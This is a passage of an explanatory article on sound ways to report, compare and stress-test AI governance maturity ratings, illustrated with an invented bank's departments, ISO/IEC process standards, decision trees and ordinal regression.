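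A study comparing companies' maturity scores with their AI incidents would have to account for mature companies finding a larger share of their own incidents. Suppose an immature company has 100 incidents a year and notices 20% of them, while a mature one has 50 and notices 90%. The records show 20 incidents at the first company and 45 at the second, so the mature company appears to have more than twice as many incidents when it actually has half as many. Counting harms that outsiders detect, such as leaked data that appears online, would reduce this bias. Researchers would also need to adjust for how many AI systems each company runs, and to rate maturity before the incidents happen, since a bad incident often prompts a company to improve.

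### A unit for each kind of harm

If researchers could establish how many incidents each maturity level prevents, they could also measure the steps between levels in incidents prevented. The invented figures below show yearly incidents per 100 AI systems at each level of testing.

| Level of testing | Privacy leaks | Unfair decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 |
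| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |

Suppose company A goes from level 1 to level 2 and company B goes from level 2 to level 3. We can't compare these gaps with the containment rule, but the table shows that B's step prevents eight leaks and A's prevents two. We can subtract and average numbers of leaks because a leak counts the same everywhere on the scale and zero means no leaks. Residual risk also makes sense, because prevented and expected leaks are in the same unit. A company with 100 systems at level 3 has prevented 10 of the 20 leaks it would otherwise expect, leaving 10.

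A's step prevented more unfair decisions than B's, eight compared with one. The same five levels therefore need one spacing for leaks and another for unfair decisions. To say which company improved more overall, we have to decide how bad a leak is compared with an unfair decision. If they are equally bad, A prevented 10 incidents and B prevented nine. If a leak is twice as bad, A scores 12 and B scores 17.

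The figures would also apply only under the study's conditions. Testing that catches most leaks from a customer chatbot may catch few from an agent with access to a company's files, and attackers may learn to avoid what the tests look for. A bank could compare its own chatbots using a spacing derived from other banks' chatbots, but it would need new data before applying it to agents.

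## Ways of reporting and comparing that hold up

A company with no evidence about the spacing of its maturity levels can still report a good deal about its AI governance. Some methods need only the order of the levels. Others add a statistical model or the decision-makers' preferences, and a few replace the levels with things people can count.

We can try them on a small example. An invented bank rates two departments, Lending and Payments, on six items with five levels each. Its dashboard shows averages and gaps:

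| | Lending | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Overall maturity, 2026 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Change since 2025 | +0.8 | no 2025 ratings |
| Average gap to target | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Lending appears to be ahead, improving quickly and closer to its targets. These are the ratings behind the dashboard:

| Item | Target | Lending 2025 | Lending 2026 | Payments 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System inventory | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
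| Bias evaluation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing before release | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Incident logging | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Shutdown procedure | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Staff training | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

### Profiles, counts and movements

The simplest sound report is the table of ratings itself. It shows that Lending's shutdown procedure got worse, which the dashboard does not show. A table with six rows is easy to read, but few board members would read one with SaferAI's 780 scores.

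A shorter report counts the items that meet their targets. Lending meets three of six in 2026, up from none in 2025, and Payments meets two. Each target is a named level of its item, so the count stays the same even if we renumber each item's levels separately. But the count treats all targets as equally important, and it gives managers a reason to work on whichever item is closest to meeting its target.

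The count also avoids a fault in the average gap, which lets levels above target offset shortfalls elsewhere. Lending is one level above target on logging and one above on training, and the dashboard subtracted those two levels from its shortfalls. Without that offset, Lending is five levels short in total and Payments is four, although Lending has the smaller published gap. If levels are commensurable, Lending's shortfall is larger under every common numbering, because three items in each department must rise from level 3 to 4, while two in Lending and only one in Payments must rise from 2 to 3.

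For changes over time, a table of movements replaces the +0.8:

| Lending's level in 2025 | Now at level 2 | Now at level 3 | Now at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | testing | bias evaluation | logging, training |
| 3 | shutdown | | inventory |

With hundreds of companies, each cell would hold a count instead of names. The table requires ratings of the same items under the same rubric in both years, so a company that rewrites its level descriptions has to rate the old evidence again using the new ones.

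### Comparisons that leave some pairs unranked

Neither department scores at least as high as the other on every item, so a report that relies only on order within items should leave them unranked. People readily accept this in other settings, such as choosing a train. Stumme and colleagues use the example of connections between two German cities, which differ in departure time, duration, transfers, expected demand and price. A traveller can discard any connection that another one matches or beats on every criterion. The rest are called Pareto optima, and choosing among them depends on what the traveller cares about.

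We can do the same with SaferAI's scores for 12 companies on four dimensions of risk management, which Stelling and colleagues combine into an overall ranking. One company's scores dominate the other's in 33 of the 66 pairs. Anthropic or OpenAI dominates each of the other ten companies, so one of those two comes first under any positive weights for the dimensions. Neither dominates the other, because Anthropic scores higher on treatment (41% against 38%) and governance (49% against 35%), while OpenAI scores higher on identification (32% against 26%) and analysis (28% against 21%). Meta and Google DeepMind, one point apart in the published ranking, don't dominate each other either.

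This removes only one source of arbitrariness, because each dimension score is itself a weighted average of ratings. Four of the 33 results also depend on ties between rounded scores. Readers still learn which half of the ranking depends on how SaferAI weighted the dimensions.

Another method counts the items on which each side leads. Lending leads Payments on three items, trails on two and ties on one. This count doesn't require levels to be comparable across items, but it treats a one-level lead the same as a three-level lead, and its results can be circular. Suppose three departments are rated on the same three items, and the first scores 3, 2, 1; the second 2, 1, 3; and the third 1, 3, 2. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two items.

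### How CMMI and ISO/IEC 33020 assign levels

The established process standards mostly assign overall levels using pass-or-fail requirements. Under Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which succeeded the Capability Maturity Model for software, an organisation reaches a level only if it satisfies every area of practice required for that level and all lower ones. Version 1.3 of CMMI for Development, released in 2010, had 22 areas: seven at level 2, eleven at level 3, and two each at levels 4 and 5. An organisation that satisfied every area except one at level 2 stayed at level 1.

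ISO/IEC 33020 (2019) rates individual processes instead of whole organisations. Assessors first rate nine attributes of a process as not, partially, largely or fully achieved, then assign the process one of six capability levels, from 0 (Incomplete) to 5 (Innovating). The standard describes these levels as an ordinal scale. *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026), from VDA QMC, the quality centre of the German car industry association, adapts the method to vehicle development. Its processes include training and testing machine learning models.

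In this version, a process reaches a level if it largely or fully achieves that level's attributes and fully achieves all the attributes below. Suppose assessors rate a company's model testing like this:

| Attribute | Belongs to level | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Process performance | 1 | fully |
| Performance management | 2 | fully |
| Work product management | 2 | largely |
| Process definition | 3 | fully |
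| Process deployment | 3 | fully |
| The four attributes above these | 4 and 5 | not |

The process is at level 2, because level 3 requires full achievement of both level 2 attributes. A better rating for work product management alone would raise it to level 3. The rule never adds ratings, and each threshold is a named rating on a particular attribute, so it doesn't require equal steps or commensurable levels. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, but readers can see them.

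A level discards most of the detail in the attribute ratings. Nine attributes with four possible ratings each allow 262,144 profiles, of which four reach level 5 and half are at level 0. ISO/IEC 33020 accordingly makes the profile of attribute ratings the main result of an assessment and the level an additional way to express that result. VDA QMC's assessment guidelines include setting a target level for each process. Comparing each process with its own target also requires no averaging.

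### Whether the ISO standards allow averages

ISO/IEC 33003, *Information technology — Process assessment — Requirements for process measurement frameworks* (2015, confirmed as current in January 2026), sets out the general rules for such methods. It requires designers to define the scale for each attribute and to specify how they combine ratings, using a statistically valid method and consistent scales. Designers must also decide whether the attributes reflect an underlying trait or together make up the quality they want to measure.

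The guidance permits averaging or summing measures that reflect a common trait "if associated assumptions are satisfied", though the clause does not list those assumptions. It states that designers may convert an interval scale to an ordinal one but not the reverse, so designers who want to average ordinal ratings need other evidence that the steps are equal. When the attributes together make up the quality being measured, the guidance accepts both weighted combinations and rules that prevent a strong attribute from compensating for a weak one.

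The guidance allows designers to remove true outliers before combining the measures. This would be dangerous for AI safety ratings, because an unusually low rating may reflect the problem a reader most needs to know about, such as a missing shutdown procedure.

ISO/IEC 33020 attaches percentages to its ratings, which makes averaging them tempting. "Partially" means more than 15% and up to 50% achievement, "largely" means more than 50% and up to 85%, and "fully" means more than 85%. *A method for aggregating ordinal process assessment measures* (2014) proposes converting such ratings into probability distributions and combining the distributions, but warns of an illusion of precision.

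Suppose four attributes are rated fully, largely, largely and partially, and every percentage within a band is equally likely. The average is 65%, with a 95% range of roughly 56% to 74% if the four are independent. Without those two assumptions, the bands guarantee only that the average lies between 50% and 80%. The narrower range therefore comes from the assumptions and not from data, since nobody has counted the items that the percentages are supposed to be a share of.

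### Minimum rules

A simpler gate takes the lowest rating as the overall result. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) applies this rule to the evidence a company can produce about an AI agent's decisions. The model gives separate levels to properties such as who acted and what the decision was based on. The overall level is the lowest among the properties that an outside party's questions test. Solozobov chose the minimum so that a high overall score could not hide a critical gap.

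The drawback is that the overall level rises only when the weakest item improves. A deployment at level 4 on the actor's identity and level 2 on the basis for decisions is at level 2 overall, and would stay there if the company raised identity to level 5. If two items are tied for lowest, raising only one of them doesn't change the overall level either.

Reporting only the worst case can hide a lot of improvement. In the security ratings by Huang and colleagues, one project, Cassava Example, started with all 54 attack techniques at the highest feasibility. Strengthening eight controls lowered the feasibility ratings by a combined 29 levels, but the worst case stayed the same. A manager's bonus tied to the worst case would not have rewarded that work.

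Comparing the lowest ratings, then the second lowest, and so on until two differ keeps the focus on weak items and loses less information than the minimum alone. From lowest to highest, Lending's ratings are 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and Payments' are 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4. Both have a minimum of 2, but Payments ranks ahead because its second-lowest rating is higher. Like the minimum, this comparison requires commensurable levels, and it lets a small advantage at the bottom outweigh any number of advantages higher up.

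### Decision trees instead of scores

Companies often use a score to decide what to do, but they can base the decision directly on the ratings. In computer security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10 by assigning numbers to verbal categories. In version 3, a flaw that attackers can exploit over a network gets 0.85 and one that requires local access gets 0.55, and a formula combines this value with other numbers.

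In 2019 Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative. It uses a decision tree. In the version from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, an analyst answers four questions:

- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw, is there only a public demonstration, or neither?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
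- Would they gain partial or total control of the software?
- Would the effect on the organisation's mission and on public well-being be low, medium or high?

Each of the 36 combinations of answers leads to one of four decisions, from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately. The answers have no numerical scores, so the decisions don't depend on assumed distances between answers.

The bank could use a small tree for new AI systems, based on whether the department meets its targets for testing and shutdown:

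| Possible harm | Both targets met | One missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | release | release after review | hold |
| Serious | release after review | hold | hold |

Lending misses both targets, so it cannot release anything new. Payments misses only the testing target and can release low-harm systems after a review.

Decision trees work well when there are only a few questions. A table with a decision for every combination of ratings on six five-level items would have 15,625 cells, and whoever filled it in would probably contradict themselves somewhere. Software can check for some contradictions. Huang and colleagues formally verified that their rules give a result for every possible set of ratings and that a stronger control never makes an attack more feasible. Rules that pass these checks can still produce unwise decisions. The people who fill in the cells make value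 judgements, as the designers of a formula do, but readers can inspect each judgement in the table.

### Trends across many organisations

A survey of several hundred companies needs some way to separate a trend from chance. Ordinal regression does this without assigning distances to the levels. The most common version is

log-odds of being at level k or above = aₖ + b × year

The model estimates a separate aₖ for each level from the data, and b is the change per year. Renumbering the levels changes neither aₖ nor b, because the model uses only the order of the levels.

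Suppose the odds of being at any given level or above rise by a factor of 1.8 in a year. With about 150 different companies each year, a 95% interval for that factor might run from 1.2 to 2.7. We can report the result as probabilities that a reader understands directly:

| Share of companies at | 2025 | 2026 | 95% interval for 2026, given the 2025 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or above | 70% | 81% | 74–86% |
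| Level 3 or above | 30% | 44% | 34–54% |
| Level 4 or above | 10% | 17% | 12–23% |

The model assumes that the odds change by the same factor at every level, so analysts should check each boundary between levels separately. In the invented survey where beginners caught up and leaders fell back, the odds of being at level 2 or above rose 11-fold, while the odds of being at level 4 fell by about four-fifths. A single factor would hide these opposite changes. When the factors differ, it is better to publish one estimate per boundary.

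The same model can adjust for sector and company size, and an extra term for each company can account for repeated ratings. The model cannot correct for a change in how strictly assessors rate, and six ratings from one department are too few to fit it.

### Values that decision-makers supply

When ratings conflict, decision-makers can still say which trade-offs they would accept. In the MACBETH method, which Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick developed in the 1990s, decision-makers compare pairs of levels and describe each difference in attractiveness with one of seven phrases, from "no difference" to "extreme". Software then searches for numbers that fit all the answers and flags inconsistent answers.

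Suppose the bank's risk committee calls the step from level 1 to 2 of the shutdown procedure weak, from 2 to 3 strong, from 3 to 4 weak, and from 4 to 5 very weak. If its answers about longer moves, such as from 1 to 3, are consistent with these, values of 0, 20, 80, 95 and 100 would fit the five levels. Other numbers would fit too, so the committee has to confirm that the chosen ones express what it means.

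Swing weights then put the items on a common scale. The committee imagines a department at the lowest level on every item and chooses the item it would most like to raise to the top level. That item gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion to how much the committee would value the same rise on them. With 100 points for shutdown, 80 for testing and 20 for logging, the weights are 50%, 40% and 10%. The difference between Payments' level 4 and Lending's level 2 on shutdown is then worth 37.5 points out of 100 to this committee (50% × (95 − 20)).

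Swing weights depend on the range of levels the committee considers. If the bank later decided that no department could be below level 3 on shutdown, the remaining swing would be much smaller and the committee would have to weight it again. Adding the values also assumes that the value of better testing doesn't depend on the level of the other items. Conjoint measurement tests for this independence.

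The method takes senior people an afternoon or more. Its result should carry a label such as "value to the risk committee, March 2026", because customers or a regulator might value the same levels differently.

### Measuring practices and outcomes directly

Many maturity items stand in for something a company could count or time. The bank might replace "testing before release" with the share of deployed systems it evaluated before release, and "shutdown procedure" with the time staff need to stop a live system in a drill. A rise from 60% to 70% of systems and a rise from 70% to 80% are both 10 percentage points, and 45 minutes is three times as long as 15.

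These measures need careful definitions. A department can raise its share of evaluated systems by counting five small models as one system, or by running shallow evaluations. It can also make its average time to contain an incident look better by leaving out incidents that are still open, which excludes the worst ones. Suppose staff contained four incidents in 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours, and a fifth is still open after 90. The average for the four closed incidents is 3.75 hours. The median of all five is 4 hours, however long the fifth stays open.

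Planting faults in a system tests how well a team detects them. If the team finds 30 of 40 faults that colleagues hid, its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. That rate applies only to the planted faults, and real ones may be harder to find.

A percentage can also be calculated from ratings. Solozobov reports how completely software could reconstruct AI agents' decisions from the available records, with results from 53.6% to 100%. The calculation gives full credit for each recoverable property and usually half for a partly recoverable one. Nobody can recover the model's reasoning, but it also gets full credit because the software substitutes a record of the inputs, constraints and permitted outputs. That property is one of seven, so it adds about 14 percentage points to every result. Without it, the lowest result would fall from 53.6% to 39.3%. Solozobov says nobody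 has calibrated the half credit independently, and describes the results as a feasibility exercise.

### Estimating the risk in numbers

The most ambitious direct measure is expected harm. Stelling and colleagues score companies against a 2025 framework by Campos and colleagues, which asks developers to state, as a probability and severity of harm, the maximum risk they will accept. Severity could be economic damage for cyberattacks and the number of deaths for biological weapons. Measurable signs of danger would then trigger measurable safeguards. No assessed company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, and all score below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

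SaferAI has tried to show how such estimates could work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted attacks. They asked experts, and language models acting as experts, how an AI system's benchmark results would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A simplified version multiplies four factors:

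50 attackers × 4 attempts a year × 2% success × $500,000 per success = $2 million a year

If an AI system raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises from $2 million to $3 million. Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Their product could then be about nine times too high or too low, so the $2 million estimate could be anything from $0.2 million to $18 million. The 50% increase is much more certain than the total, because the other three factors cancel when we divide one estimate by the other.

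Critics doubt that the inputs are good enough for this treatment. Cohere's safety framework excludes some risks, including self-replicating AI systems, partly because Cohere considers studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Brown and Cox's objection to terrorism models also applies, because attackers adapt to defences. Huang and colleagues deliberately left attack frequency out of their method.

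These are good reasons to publish wide ranges and distrust a single figure, but weaker reasons to make no estimate, because a company that releases a system has already treated the risk as acceptable. An explicit model at least lets two experts find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success. The inputs are also much easier to check for the bank's routine systems, which have frequent small incidents on record, than for catastrophes that have never happened.

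### Why managers want a single number

Managers have sensible reasons to ask for one score. A board with only ten minutes for AI governance can use it to decide quickly whether to ask questions. A score is also easy to set targets for and track from year to year. Stelling and colleagues argue that numerical baselines help outsiders see whether practices improve, and that companies respond to public assessment when it affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

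The bank can open the full profile whenever an average falls, and it can use averages to choose which of 40 departments to examine first. It can also track its own average over time, provided the items, rubric and assessors stay the same and somebody checks that the direction of change does not depend on how the maturity levels are numbered. The bank should not use a difference of 0.2 to rank departments or pay bonuses.

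An average also lets a high score on one item offset a low score on another. *Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of training slides from the European Commission's research centre, describes the arithmetic mean as assuming perfect and constant substitutability. In the bank's average, better staff training can therefore make up for a weaker shutdown procedure.

If a board insists on one number, the report can say how many targets were met. "Three of six" is as short as an average score of 3.2, and readers can find out which three they were.

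### Stress-testing a published average

If the bank must publish the average anyway, it can test the conclusions readers will draw from it. ISO/IEC 33003 already requires designers to test how sensitive a composite is to its scales, method of combination and weights. The bank should also use an independent second assessor.

Suppose the second assessor agrees on 14 of the 18 ratings. For 2025, she rates Lending 1 instead of 2 on training. For 2026, she rates Lending 2 instead of 3 on bias evaluation and 3 instead of 4 on logging, and she rates Payments 3 instead of 2 on training. Her 2026 averages are 2.8 for Lending and 3.2 for Payments, which reverses the published order.

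The bank then renumbers the levels for all items together and, separately, gives one item more weight than the others:

| Conclusion | Renumbering the levels | Changing one weight | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending has a higher average than in 2025 | always holds | fails if shutdown has over 6 times the weight of each other item | holds |
| Lending has a higher average than Payments | fails if the step from 2 to 3 is over twice the step from 3 to 4 | fails if shutdown has over 1.5 times the weight | fails |
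| Lending has a larger total shortfall than Payments | always holds | fails if inventory or training has over twice the weight | holds |
| Lending misses its testing and shutdown targets | always holds | always holds | holds |
| Lending's average gap is 0.5 | fails | fails | fails (0.8) |

The thresholds are more useful than a simple pass or fail. A reader can accept that Lending's average rose, because hardly anyone would give the shutdown procedure six times the weight of every other item. But many people would give it twice the weight, which is enough to put Payments ahead.

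Software could instead try thousands of random numberings. If it drew the sizes of the steps independently from the same exponential distribution, Lending would have the higher average in two-thirds of them. That share depends on how the steps are drawn, so it is not the probability that Lending is more mature. It also helps to change the numbering and the weights together, because a conclusion may hold when either changes alone but fail when both do.

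### The dashboard rebuilt

The bank's new dashboard replaces the averages with results that readers can check. It also includes two direct measures. All the figures are invented. The ranges show where the assessors disagreed.

| | Lending | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Targets met, 2026 | 3 of 6 | 2 or 3 of 6 |
| Below target (current level, target) | bias evaluation (2 or 3, 4), testing (2, 4), shutdown (2, 4) | inventory (3, 4), bias evaluation (3, 4), testing (3, 4), possibly training (2 or 3, 3) |
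| New low-harm systems | hold | release after review |
| New systems that could do serious harm | hold | hold |
| Items up, down and unchanged since 2025 | 3 or 4 up, 1 down, 1 or 2 unchanged | no 2025 ratings |
| Deployed systems evaluated before release | 9 of 14 | 5 of 5 |
| Time to stop a live system in a drill | 45 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Overall comparison | unranked | unranked |

With the old dashboard, the bank would probably have praised Lending and sent help to Payments. The new one shows that the most urgent job is fixing Lending's shutdown procedure, which has slipped from level 3 to level 2 and takes 45 minutes. Payments evaluates every system before release but needs to test more thoroughly. The bank can start on both jobs without deciding which department is more mature.
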